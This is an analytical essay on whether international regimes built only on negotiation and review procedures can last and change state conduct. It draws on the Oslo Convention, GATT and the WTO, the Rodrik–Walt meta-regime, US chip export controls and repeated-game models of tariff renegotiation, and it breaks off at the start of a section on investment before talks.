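# Can international regimes last on procedure alone? Negotiation and review without substantive limits, from trade to advanced AI

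## What a procedure-only regime is and what it means for one to last

Governments that want to restrain one another can agree on a limit or on a procedure. For example, a treaty on tariffs, the taxes a country charges on imports, might cap every member's tariff on shoes at 10%. Another might let each member charge any rate, provided it consults the others before raising it. A 30% tariff would break the first treaty but be lawful under the second, as long as the government had given notice and taken part in the talks.

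In December 1930, early in the Great Depression, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden signed the Oslo Convention, which set no maximum for any duty. In Hansard's *Oslo Fiscal Convention*, the British trade minister William Graham explained its terms to Parliament. A member had to give at least 15 days' notice of any new or higher duty. If another member objected, the duty could not take effect until a month after its announcement, which left time to talk. If the talks failed, the duty could take effect anyway, and the injured government could then withdraw from the convention, either entirely or only in relation to the member that had imposed the duty.

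Arrangements like this are procedure-only regimes. They oblige their members to negotiate, consult, report or submit to review, but set no substantive limits. A substantive limit is an agreed rule about what members may not do or must achieve, such as the 10% cap. Can a regime work without one? Governments bound only by procedure may behave differently as a result, and may still do so twenty years later, or they may learn to follow the procedure without changing what they do. The economist Dani Rodrik and the political scientist Stephen Walt have proposed a world order that relies heavily on procedure, through what they call a meta-regime. The question also arises for AI. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that the Trump administration appears to have rejected multilateral agreements, and suggests that the major powers could still deal with AI risks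 in less institutionalised formats.

### The parts of a regime

In political science, a "regime" is more than the text of a treaty. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gave the standard definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in some area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour defined in terms of rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid specific actions. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making and carrying out collective choices.

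The Oslo Convention rested on the principle that sudden tariff rises damage relations and the norm that a government owes its neighbours a hearing before it hurts them. It also had a procedure and rules, including a specific requirement of 15 days' notice. It had no rule about the duty itself. A procedure-only regime therefore lacks only part of one of Krasner's four components, but without that part nobody can point to an agreed rule and say that a given tariff is too high.

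Krasner held that members can rewrite a regime's rules and procedures and still have the same regime, but that if they abandon its principles and norms, they have a different regime or none. On that view, a calendar of meetings with no shared norm behind it is hardly a regime. Susan Strange, writing in the volume Krasner edited, doubted that the concept was useful, because shifts in bargaining power or national interest so easily upset the arrangements called regimes. Her objection is strongest where no written limit holds anyone to an earlier bargain. Most of the volume's contributors took a middle position, that regimes can matter where states acting separately would all end up worse off, but not where each state cares only about its lead over the others.

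### From consultation to adjudication

Much of the evidence about procedures and limits comes from trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) dates from 1947. Its much more comprehensive successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), opened on 1 January 1995 (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, 2013). Members bargain in long rounds and record the results as tariff bindings, which are ceilings that each government promises its trading partners not to exceed. Under the basic norm of most-favoured-nation treatment, a government that cuts a tariff for one member must, with some exceptions, cut it for all. The idea is older than GATT. When Belgium and the Netherlands agreed on a 10% tariff reduction in 1932, *A Low-Tariff Group* (The Spectator, 1932) noted the difficulty that any country with a most-favoured-nation clause in its treaty with either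 of them could claim the same reduction, however high its own tariffs.

Under GATT, either party to a trade dispute could veto the report of the panel that heard it. The WTO reversed this rule, so a report now stands unless the members unanimously reject it, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* The system has since lost much of its force because the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and losing governments have been able to stall cases by appealing.

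There are many kinds of regime between the Oslo Convention and the WTO. At one end of the range, members only consult. Next are regimes in which members report on their own policies, and other members or a secretariat examine the reports. The peer reviews of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich economies, often work roughly like this. In a third group, reviewers also have a standard to judge by, but a vague one. De Burca and colleagues describe the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities this way, as a set of open-ended goals with continuous reporting and monitoring. At the other end, limits are binding and a tribunal applies them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) puts the WTO's agreement on intellectual property there.

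Most regimes mix procedure with substantive limits. GATT set tariff ceilings, but its Article 23 also let a government complain about a measure that broke no rule if the measure undermined a benefit the government had expected from the agreement. The Paris Agreement on climate change combines a duty to report with targets that each country sets for itself. A single clause is therefore often easier to place on the scale than a whole treaty. Regimes also move along the scale. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a convention whose commitments Abbott and colleagues describe as mostly "general, even hortatory", and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later.

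### Binding, enforced and limited

A procedure-only regime can be legally binding, though people easily take "procedure-only" to mean "non-binding". Abbott and colleagues break legalisation into obligation (whether a commitment binds states in law), precision (how exactly the rules define the conduct they require) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules). Each can be high while the others are low, and the strictness of the content is a separate question. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, similarly distinguishes an agreement's legal form from the amount of change it requires.

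A legal obligation can therefore be binding without setting any substantive limit. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile had to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the sea. The Court found that Chile had no such obligation, but its *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) describes what one would require. States that bind themselves to negotiate must do so in good faith, so they may not insist on their own position without contemplating any change to it. But they generally don't have to reach agreement. Parties can accept a stricter duty, and the Court cites Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers disarmament talks, as an obligation to achieve a precise result.

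A regime can also set a substantive limit without binding law. In 1988 the Basel Committee of banking supervisors agreed on a minimum level of capital for international banks, but its conclusions, as Raustiala notes, have no legal force.

Enforcement is separate from substantive limits. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water sets a binding and quite precise limit but gives almost no authority to any third party. The Oslo Convention set no limit but did have a sanction of sorts, because an injured government could leave at 15 days' notice. It could do so even if the other government had only heard its objections and gone ahead.

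### Persistence and effectiveness

A regime is persistent if it goes on meeting and keeps its members. It is effective if its members behave differently than they would without it. A regime can be either without the other. The examples below illustrate these outcomes, not types of regime, and most of the regimes had at least some substantive limits.

| | Changed members' conduct | Little sign of changed conduct |
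|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | GATT, 1947–1994 | The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution |
| **Did not last** | The Bretton Woods exchange-rate rules, 1958–1971 | The "Tariff Truce" convention of 1930 |

Downs and colleagues count trade, along with European integration, as the best example of cooperation that kept deepening. The Bretton Woods monetary regime had clear rules on exchange rates and on how governments could change them. De Burca and colleagues argue that in regimes of this type the formal rules shape what most states can do almost all of the time. Bretton Woods still ended in 1971, so clear limits don't guarantee that a regime will last.

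The entry for the Mediterranean Plan is less certain. Downs and colleagues call the plan an embarrassing failure because governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. But pollution might have increased faster without the plan, so the rise does not establish whether the plan failed. The Tariff Truce is easier to classify. Governments signed it on 24 March 1930, but the date of entry into force is blank in the treaty record, the UK Parliament's *General Convention signed at the Preliminary Conference* (1930).

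Persistence is the easier of the two to observe, since anyone can count members and meetings, but it is also the more misleading, because some international organisations survive in name long after their work has stopped. Kahler describes the WTO as "weakened and sidelined" while its membership continues to grow.

### Drift, and the difficulty of proving it

Drift is the loss of effectiveness while the formal procedures stay in place. It is close to what Krasner called the weakening of a regime, in which the regime's parts become less coherent or practice increasingly departs from its norms and rules. In a procedure-only regime, though, drift can begin without any such departure, because a government can file every notice on time, attend every review and still do exactly what it had planned without breaking a rule.

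Evidence of drift therefore has to show that the procedure once changed what governments did and no longer does. Useful signs would be that governments used to amend their plans after consultation and have stopped, or that they have shifted policy to instruments the procedure does not cover. Poor attendance and late reports are weaker signs, because the procedure can still restrain governments despite them.

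The Oslo Convention is a hard case. Koht (1938), in *The Oslo Convention and After*, admitted that its practical obligations "did not go very far", though as Norway's foreign minister he had good reason to present it favourably. Governments did sometimes back down. Belgium gave up a planned duty on certain papers and cardboard in 1934 after Finland, Norway and Sweden objected, and Norway dropped a higher duty on celery in 1937 after Belgium protested. Meanwhile, several members had turned to import quotas and exchange controls, which the requirement to give notice of tariffs did not cover.

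Three members had already restricted trade when the convention took effect on 7 February 1932. According to Koht, Belgium introduced licences and quotas in June 1931, the Netherlands passed its emergency import law in November, and Denmark adopted exchange control on 30 January 1932. The convention did not lose its influence over trade policy through drift, because it had never had any. The group itself outlasted the tariff question. In August 1939, according to the United Press Association's *Oslo Convention*, the Belgian cabinet proposed that the signatories appeal jointly for peace.

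Even the celery duty is not proof, since Norway might have dropped it anyway. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the regime, and counting how often governments keep their promises does not solve this problem. Downs and colleagues made this argument against what they called the managerial school, scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment plays little part in it. Those scholars blamed lapses on unclear texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, which talk and technical help could remedy. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose their treaties, so high compliance may mean only that a treaty required little. Similarly, a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

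On this account, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Some famous agreements look shallow by this measure. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it was building. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

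Downs and colleagues support the argument with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they did not cooperate. As a treaty cuts deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty. In the usual notation for repeated games, cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, L is what the cheat loses in each period of the tariff war that follows, T is the number of periods the war lasts, and δ is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment, for which the bracket adds up to 19, supports a cut of only about 37%.

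The paper concedes some of the argument's limits. If most international problems are coordination problems, where nobody gains by cheating, enforcement matters much less. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War look deep and had no enforcement provisions, although the Soviet Union's collapse makes their baseline hard to establish. Downs and colleagues also grant that new ideas, technology, relative prices and domestic change have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Procedure could therefore help if talk is one way ideas spread, but they add that policymakers know little about how to change preferences deliberately.

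The selection problem is extreme for a procedure-only regime. Its required depth is zero because members promise only to meet and talk, so we should expect near-perfect compliance whether or not the regime works. The paper does allow that the cooperation a treaty achieves may differ from the cooperation it requires, and anything a procedure-only regime accomplishes must be part of that difference. Measuring it requires a baseline, either the state of policy when the regime began or the trend in the years before. Both are crude, as the paper says of its own estimates. Selection can also make procedure look worse than it is, because governments may settle for consultation in exactly those disputes where they cannot agree on a limit. This would bias a simple comparison with regimes that have limits.

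## The Rodrik–Walt proposal for a world order built on procedure

The fullest recent case for starting with procedure came out of the first US–China trade war. In October 2019, 37 economists and legal scholars, most of them at American or Chinese universities, asked the two governments to negotiate differently. Five were Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Economists call for alternative path to US China trade wars* (2019). Jeffrey Lehman of NYU Shanghai, Yang Yao of Peking University and Dani Rodrik convened the group. In the US-China Trade Policy Working Group's *Joint Statement* (2019), they complained that both sides could imagine only that China would remake its economy along Western lines or that the two economies would "decouple". They proposed instead that each country keep its own industrial policies and protect itself against the side effects of the other's. Only policies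 that benefit one country by harming another would be prohibited.

Rodrik then took the idea well beyond trade with Stephen Walt, a realist in international relations, meaning he thinks that states must look first to their own security because there is no government above them. In *How to Build A Better Order*, a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they called the scheme a "meta-regime", a process for working out which rules, if any, should apply to a dispute. Rodrik and Walt (2024), in *How to construct a new global order*, set it out in full and applied it to Taiwan, high technology, the war in Ukraine and human rights.

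To join, a state has to accept that disputed policies fall into four categories, but not anyone's view of which policies belong in which. Rodrik and Walt expect plenty of disagreement about that and think it would be useful, because governments would have to explain what they were doing and why they objected to the other side's conduct.

The proposal asks for little because the United States and China don't share enough values or interests to write detailed rules together. There is also a historical reason. Bibow (2026), in *Globalization—Quo Vadis?*, links Rodrik's preference for light rules to a warning from the economic historian Kevin O'Rourke that governments eventually abandon rules that constrain them too tightly. O'Rourke's main example is the gold standard, which many countries restored after the First World War and then had to give up in the Depression.

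### The four categories

Prohibited actions are those that every party regards as illegitimate. Rodrik and Walt begin with actions most governments already condemn, such as conquest, attacks on foreign ships on the high seas and violations of diplomatic immunity. States break these norms, but they usually deny it or plead special circumstances, which Rodrik and Walt take as a sign that the norms have some influence.

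In economics, this category covers beggar-thy-neighbour policies, where the gain at home comes directly from the loss abroad and would not exist without it. Almost any policy can hurt foreigners. A country that educates its children better will compete harder in skilled industries, and a lower speed limit reduces oil exporters' earnings, but the benefits of these policies don't depend on those losses.

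Rodrik (2020), in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, states the idea formally. The home country's welfare is

u = w(a) + T(a − b)

where a is the level of some policy at home, say a tariff, and b is its level abroad. The function w gives the policy's effect on the home economy by itself, and T is the income that the policy moves from one country to the other. Whatever home gains through T, the foreign country loses.

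Suppose, for example, that a tariff of size a costs the country that imposes it a²/2, and that the transfer T it receives is its own tariff minus its neighbour's. A country that alone imposes a tariff of 1 gains 1 − ½ = ½, while its neighbour loses 1. A tariff of 1 is each country's best choice whatever the other does. But if both impose it, the transfers cancel and each ends up with −½, whereas both would have zero if neither imposed a tariff. Without T, neither would want a tariff. A research subsidy is different because a government may want it for its own sake, even if it also hurts foreign competitors.

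Rodrik could think of only a few clear cases: tariffs that a large country uses to force down the price of its imports (the "optimum tariff"), international monopolies and cartels, trade surpluses pursued to shift unemployment abroad, and tax havens that attract profits on paper without real investment.

Negotiated adjustments cover harmful policies that the injured country can get removed by offering something in return. The US-China Trade Policy Working Group expected this to work where the injured country loses more from the policy than the other country gains, since there is then a deal that benefits both. Most trade deals work this way, with one tariff cut exchanged for another, as do arms control agreements.

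If no bargain is possible, each country acts independently. The first keeps its policy, and the injured country may protect itself, provided its response is "well-calibrated", by which Rodrik and Walt mean that it aims only to reduce the damage. A government may not use the response to punish the other country or weaken it in the long run, and may not retaliate in an unrelated field. For example, a country may ban imports of toys with too much lead in order to protect its children, but not in order to force the exporter to change its own lead rules.

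The remaining category, multilateral governance, covers policies that affect third countries. These include policies on climate change and pandemics, as well as trade deals in which two countries give each other privileges that disadvantage a third.

Rodrik and Walt expect close partners to agree on many prohibitions and negotiate often, but they expect great-power rivals to agree on few prohibitions and make many independent responses. Between the United States and China, the meta-regime would therefore consist mostly of the calibration test for independent responses.

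### The chip controls as a test case

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chip-design software, chipmaking machines and parts for those machines, partly to keep the best chips from China's AI industry. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described the policy as "a small yard and a high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies with plain military uses. Rodrik and Walt disagree, arguing that the purpose was to keep China as far behind as possible, which makes the controls a beggar-thy-neighbour policy and so prohibited under their proposal.

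But an action is prohibited only if *all* parties consider it illegitimate, and the United States does not consider its own controls illegitimate. Rodrik and Walt argue that the controls should be prohibited, but under their own definition the United States would have to agree.

The two governments could try to bargain instead. China would have to offer something Washington valued more than the controls. There may be no such thing, because Rodrik and Walt make an exception for a state that believes a barrier will improve its relative position over the long run. If the talks failed, the United States could keep its controls as an independent measure, as long as it tied them to specific threats. China could subsidise its own chipmakers to limit the damage, but could not cut off an unrelated export to punish the Americans. Third countries would also deserve a hearing. When Washington banned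 American firms from supplying the Chinese company Huawei, telecoms operators in at least 170 countries depended on Huawei's equipment, and Rodrik and Walt think the United States should have dealt with this multilaterally.

China is the injured party if the account starts with the controls, but if it starts with China's military build-up, the controls are a response and the question is whether they are proportionate. Rodrik and Walt treat the controls both ways. They say there is little doubt that the policy is beggar-thy-neighbour, but a few paragraphs later they ask whether the controls were "truly well-calibrated", which only matters if such controls are permissible in principle.

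The beggar-thy-neighbour label is also less certain than they suggest. When China restricts exports of rare earths, minerals used in electronics, foreign buyers pay more and Chinese manufacturers get cheaper inputs. When the United States bars a firm from selling a chip to China, the firm loses that sale, and the country hopes to gain security. That gain depends on China's loss, but every arms embargo works that way, and few people would want to forbid them all. Rodrik and Walt allow policies with a reasonable security justification, so the dispute is over whether this justification is reasonable, which the beggar-thy-neighbour test can't settle. Their suggestion that a government should have to state the specific harm it fears is more practical, because otherwise "national security" could excuse anything.

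Former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers also treats this as a matter of degree. In *The China Economic Challenge*, Summers (2025) supports controls on the most sensitive technologies with military uses, but warns that shutting China out of AI could make it act from insecurity.

### Would the scheme sustain itself?

Rodrik and Walt intend the meta-regime to be self-sustaining. Joining requires little of states, so even rivals can join. Members have to give public reasons for their actions. Members that give bad reasons damage their reputations, while those that show restraint earn trust, which lets them negotiate and prohibit more. The scheme needs no court because other states punish violations.

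Joining is easy on paper, since a state commits itself to no particular outcome and can try the scheme on one subject at a time. Rodrik and Walt hope the meta-regime will help to reveal which powers really want a milder order. A refusal to join something so undemanding would be revealing. A decision to join would reveal less, because a government that meant to ignore the scheme could sign up as easily as a sincere one, and only its later conduct would show its intentions.

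Joining would also leave some countries worse off. In the tariff example, both countries gain from a ban because they are identical. Rodrik points out that a large country may do better in a tariff war than under free trade, and that members of a cartel would lose income if a rule stopped them from using their monopoly. Tax havens would also lose income under a ban. These states have no reason to accept an effective prohibition unless somebody compensates them.

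The best example of giving public reasons comes from Britain. A centre that opened there in 2010 examined Huawei's equipment for security flaws. A board that included a Huawei representative oversaw the centre, which published its reports. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the security worries had a technical basis, which would have made it harder for officials to invent them as cover for protecting domestic firms. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G network in 2020, but Rodrik and Walt concede that the decision seems to have owed more to American pressure than to the centre's work.

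They also assume that governments want to look innocent, writing that violators "rarely if ever" announce that they have knowingly broken a norm. Stephen Miran, who chaired President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers until February 2026, came close in June 2026. He defended Trump's tariffs as an optimum tariff, which works by making foreigners pay. Rodrik replied in *The world's robber baron* (Oman Observer) that this was the archetypal beggar-thy-neighbour policy, and that recent evidence suggests Americans are paying most or all of the tariffs anyway.

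Miran's candour counts against the assumption that states will hide such motives, but it supports the idea that stated reasons matter. Rodrik argues that national security and reviving manufacturing are at least plausible aims for a tariff, whereas a government that openly tries to extract money from foreigners can expect them to retaliate.

Rodrik believes that the United States has greatly damaged its reputation through its tariffs, though he admits that the damage is hard to measure. But Stiglitz and Rodrik (2024), in *Rethinking Global Governance*, observe that when the United States or the European Union breaks a rule at the expense of weaker countries, there are typically no consequences, while a small country that does the same may face severe ones. If so, reputation mainly restrains weaker states, which can do the least damage.

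The hope that trust will grow assumes that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other. In Rodrik and Walt's own account of the war in Ukraine, early restraint on both sides gave way to escalation. At first the United States ruled out sending troops or enforcing a no-fly zone, and Russia kept the fighting inside Ukraine. Later the West sent heavier weapons, the US defence secretary spoke of weakening Russia, and Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities. War is a harsh test, and the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is more encouraging, since it reduced the risk of collisions between the two adversaries' ships. But it was a specific agreement, so it does little to show that talks build trust when they end without one.

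Robert Howse, a law professor who joined the 2019 US-China Trade Policy Working Group, doubted that rivals could easily turn its ideas into enforceable agreements. In his concurring note to the group's statement, he expected informal understandings at first, which would last as long as both sides found them useful. He also wanted clearly visible benchmarks for compliance, because outsiders often cannot see the motives or even the effects of a government's domestic policies.

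The remaining issue is enforcement. Trump's 2025 tariffs gave other states a nearly ideal occasion to enforce a norm, but in August of that year Rodrik judged in *Where Is the Global resistance to Trump?* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) that, with few exceptions, their responses had "left much to be desired". Yet he had argued against retaliation, because he thought Trump was indifferent to the damage that high tariffs would do to the American economy. China retaliated and vowed to match every further increase. Both countries eventually lowered their tariffs, which is consistent with Rodrik's view that retaliation can deter but doesn't prove it. Europe, whose share of world trade is similar to China's, did much less.

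The scheme's own rules on retaliation create a further difficulty. Rodrik and Walt expect vigorous retaliation against prohibited actions, but otherwise the injured state may only limit its own losses. Whether China was entitled to match the American tariffs therefore depends on whether those tariffs were prohibited, and members may disagree about that. Each side could call its own tariffs a measured response and the other's a violation. In the model that Downs and colleagues used, by contrast, both countries know what counts as cheating.

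Rodrik and Walt acknowledge that the framework may be "ultimately toothless" and that the United States may do what it can get away with, but they consider this reading too harsh. Sullivan felt obliged to justify the chip controls with his "small yard, high fence" doctrine, which they take as proof that even great powers want others to regard their policies as legitimate.

It is fair evidence that governments like to justify themselves. To show that the scheme constrains governments, one would need a case in which having to justify a policy made a government narrow it, and Rodrik and Walt argue that the chip controls were much broader than the doctrine implied. Norway's withdrawn duty on celery was a modest case, but something like it would be better evidence.

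Rodrik and Walt also consider the opposite objection, that states already behave this way without having adopted the scheme. They welcome this as a sign that their proposal is not utopian. It makes the proposal easier to believe but also reduces what the proposal could change. They predict that formally adopting the categories would still build trust and make rivals less likely to misread each other, but nobody has tried it.

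### How much of it is procedure?

A state can join the meta-regime without accepting a limit on any specific policy. Once it has joined, it is subject to three substantive limits: a ban on beggar-thy-neighbour policies, the calibration test, and the requirement that no great power pursue global primacy.

The prohibition has drawn the most precise criticism. In *Beggar-Thy-Neighbor vs. Protectionism as Frameworks for the Trading System* (2024), a trade lawyer asks how anyone would write it as a legal rule, whether the benefit must go to the whole economy or can go to a single interest group, and how a complainant would prove that the harm abroad made the benefit possible. The lawyer would rather rely on protectionism, meaning a policy's aim of favouring domestic firms over foreign ones, because trade adjudicators already know how to apply the idea.

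This objection is strong if a tribunal is to decide cases, and it applied especially to the 2019 version. In a footnote, the US-China Trade Policy Working Group proposed prohibiting only policies adopted with the express purpose of gaining at others' expense, and left policies that merely had that effect to negotiation. Stiglitz and Rodrik later conceded that intent is hard to establish. A central bank may cut interest rates to stimulate its economy, and the cut may work mainly by weakening the currency and taking business from other countries, whether or not the bank admits or even knows this. Still, a test for protectionism could not replace the test for intent in the chip dispute. The controls deprive American firms of customers, so a rule against favouring domestic firms would probably miss what China objects to.

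Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank and a member of the 2019 US-China Trade Policy Working Group, objected to the treatment of developing countries. As a poor country moves into more advanced industries, it inevitably takes business from richer ones. In his note to the group's statement, Lin argued that requiring the poor country to compensate them, or letting them put up barriers to protect themselves, could deprive it of its right to develop. A barrier might have this effect even if it passed the calibration test.

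Feng Lu of Peking University, another member of the US-China Trade Policy Working Group, wanted existing trade rules to limit both negotiation and self-protection. Robert Staiger, an economist at Dartmouth, proposed that both countries return to the tariffs they had promised at the WTO and pursue their grievances through its procedures. The group as a whole described its scheme as consistent with WTO rules, so in 2019 the procedure was meant to supplement thousands of existing tariff bindings.

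Rodrik and Walt treat giving up the pursuit of primacy as a condition for their whole scheme. In *Reimagining the Global Economic Order*, Rodrik (2023) lists it as one of two "essential prerequisites", the other being that governments first repair their own economies and societies. He and Walt argue that primacy is out of reach anyway. The United States and China are both huge, nuclear-armed and separated by an ocean, so neither can hope to eliminate the other. But Rodrik and Walt admit that the meta-regime will be "of only modest value" if either country still sees the rivalry as a zero-sum contest for primacy.

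Critics have attacked this condition from the start. In October 2022 the hosts of a podcast, War on the Rocks' *Searching for the Elusive Rules-Based Order*, asked how realistic the proposal was when some Americans resent any constraint on US power. In Foreign Policy In Focus' *Dani Rodrik on the Post Neoliberal World*, Walden Bello, a longtime critic of globalisation, agrees with much of Rodrik's economics but thinks Rodrik badly underestimates how disruptive the United States has become. He sees no point in designing an order that the United States is "determined to wreck", and thinks countries should work with whichever partners they can while protecting themselves from Washington. Miran's defence of the tariffs makes this objection harder to dismiss than it was in 2022. The objection does not rule out a meta-regime among other countries, although Rodrik and Walt designed theirs mainly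 for the great powers.

The proposal therefore relies on procedure alone only at the point of entry. Overall, it is closer to the regimes that give members a standard to judge by, but a vague one. Rodrik's 2020 article contains a purer version of the procedural idea. In it he proposes binding global rules for beggar-thy-neighbour policies and for global public goods such as a stable climate, and would leave most other policies to national governments, subject only to procedural safeguards such as transparency and the use of scientific evidence. Since then he has put more weight on the substantive limit. Stiglitz and Rodrik make it their first principle that countries may do as they please unless they beggar their neighbours or, in the case of the largest economies, impose significant costs on poorer countries. In *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), Rodrik argues for a "thinner"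 globalisation. Bibow summarises his view as international cooperation in the few areas where it is needed to prevent beggar-thy-neighbour policies, with national action taking priority in many others.

Without the three limits, members would still have to sort their disputes into categories, explain their actions and look for bargains. These duties are weaker than those in the Oslo Convention, because Rodrik and Walt specify no notice period and no delay during talks. An injured state could retaliate as harshly as it liked, in any field. A large country could also impose an optimum tariff, explain it, and then ask its neighbours what they would offer in return for its removal.

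## What bargaining theory predicts when nothing is ruled out

Rodrik and Walt hope that rivals who keep explaining themselves and negotiating will come to trust each other more. Economists who model trade agreements are mostly less hopeful about talks without substantive limits, for two reasons. Governments that can always renegotiate find it hard to punish a breach. And if one side has to invest before the talks begin, the other side can take advantage of that investment when they negotiate.

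### Renegotiation after a breach

In a simple model, two countries each choose a high or a low tariff every year. If both choose low tariffs, each gets 3 a year, and if both choose high tariffs, each gets 1. If only one chooses a high tariff, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These payoffs measure how much each government likes the result, which may differ from how well its citizens do. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) observe that the literature generally judges trade agreements by governments' preferences.

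In any single year, a high tariff is better for a government whatever the other one does. But each can also threaten to respond in later years. Suppose both start with low tariffs, and if either cheats, both charge high tariffs forever. As before, δ is the weight a government gives to the next period. An honest government gets 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays as long as

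δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

so low tariffs can last if both governments care at least half as much about next year as about this one.

This game has no treaty, court or written tariff limit. It requires only that both governments know what counts as cheating and expect a response to it. So far, a procedure-only regime has no obvious disadvantage.

The punishment is the weak point because it also hurts the victim, which gets 1 a year instead of 3 while it lasts. Both countries would gain by calling it off, and if they can talk at any time, they will presumably do so straight away. The cheat then gets 5 in the first year and 3 in every later year, which is 2 more than it would get by being honest, no matter how much it cares about the future. The same is true for the other government, so both cheat and the low tariffs end.

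Now suppose the two governments have to wait before they can talk, and tariffs stay high in the meantime. At δ = 0.9, the cheat loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from a one-year wait. That is less than the 2 it gained, so it still comes out ahead. With a two-year wait it loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is more than it gained. Two years are enough to deter any government with a δ above about 0.62, so a short wait works nearly as well as permanent punishment. But after a breach, both governments would rather skip the wait, and even if they had written it into a treaty, they could agree to ignore it.

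Klimenko, Ramey and Watson (2008), in *Recurrent trade agreements and the value of external enforcement*, based a theory of the WTO's purpose on this problem. The tariff game above simplifies their argument. In their model, countries in a repeated relationship can always renegotiate their agreement. Keck and Schropp (2007), in *Indisputably Essential*, identify as crucial the assumption that a country's bargaining power does not depend on how it has behaved. If a breach changes neither the two countries' bargaining power nor the deals open to them, they will strike the same deal after it as they would have without it. Past conduct then has no consequences, and Klimenko and colleagues conclude that cooperation cannot last without an outside institution.

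The institution doesn't need the power to coerce. It can set penalties, or delay resolving a dispute while both countries go without the benefits of cooperation. According to Keck and Schropp, it must have the authority to rule on disputes, and the parties must not be able to influence its verdict or control the delay. It must also be able to verify what happened. For example, an escape clause for emergencies is only feasible if the institution can tell whether there was an emergency.

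This result counts against many treaties with limits as much as it does against procedure-only regimes. If two governments enforce a tariff binding entirely by themselves, they can renegotiate after every breach, and the binding fails just as an unwritten understanding would. On this theory, the outside institution matters most, and a limit is useful because it gives the institution something to rule on.

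Procedure alone could help in this game, because a government that cheats gets 5 only if it surprises its partner. If it has to announce a higher tariff early enough for the partner to raise its own on the same day, its payoff falls straight from 3 to 1, so it has no reason to cheat. The Oslo Convention's notice period could have worked this way, because the other members could announce higher duties in response while they waited. But a government can also break its promise to give notice, and the punishment for that would be just as easy to negotiate away.

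### Does a breach weaken the cheat?

Scholars disagree about whether past conduct affects bargaining power. Keck and Schropp cite a 2001 model by the economist Rodney Ludema in which a breach does affect later talks, but Klimenko and colleagues reject that approach. Suppose a breach does affect later talks, so that the cheat has to keep its tariff low for a year while the victim charges a high one. The cheat gets 0 that year instead of 3, a loss worth 2.7 at δ = 0.9, which is more than it gained by cheating. The victim gets 5, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheat would rather serve the penalty at once than face another year of mutual high tariffs with the penalty still to come. Low tariffs can therefore last without any outside institution, even if the two governments talk constantly.

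Buzard (2016), in *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying*, considers a similar penalty, in which the offender charges no tariff for a time. She knows of no trade agreement that uses such a penalty, which lends some support to Klimenko and colleagues' view that a country that cheated would not accept worse terms. Their assumption seems most plausible for very large economies, since exporters want access to those markets whatever the governments there have done.

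Economists also disagree about whether delay is a penalty. In the tariff game, delay hurts the country that cheats because both countries charge high tariffs while they wait. But WTO remedies only look forward, so a government that loses a case generally owes nothing for the harm it did before the ruling. During the case, it can keep its illegal tariff while its partner is supposed to keep tariffs low, so it gains about 5 a year until the judges finish. Wilfred Ethier, whom Keck and Schropp discuss, models slow proceedings in roughly this way, as a period when a government can break the rules unpunished. Delay deters cheating only if it suspends the benefits for both sides, and the actual WTO looks closer to Ethier's model than to that of Klimenko and colleagues.

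Long punishments have another drawback when governments face lobbies. In Buzard's model, the two countries' executives agree on tariffs at the start. In each later period, firms that compete with imports decide how hard to lobby, and the legislature sets the actual tariff. A longer trade war is worse for the legislature but better for these firms, which earn more behind high tariffs and so have more reason to provoke one. Longer punishments are better if the lobby is weak, but the best punishment gets shorter as the lobby grows stronger. With a strong lobby, a threat of permanent retaliation could help cause the breach it is meant to prevent.

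### Investment before the talks

The other problem arises even if nobody breaks a promise. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of the outcomes that the parties may still consider. The contract rules out everything else, and the parties bargain freely over what is on the list. Without a contract, every outcome is on the list.

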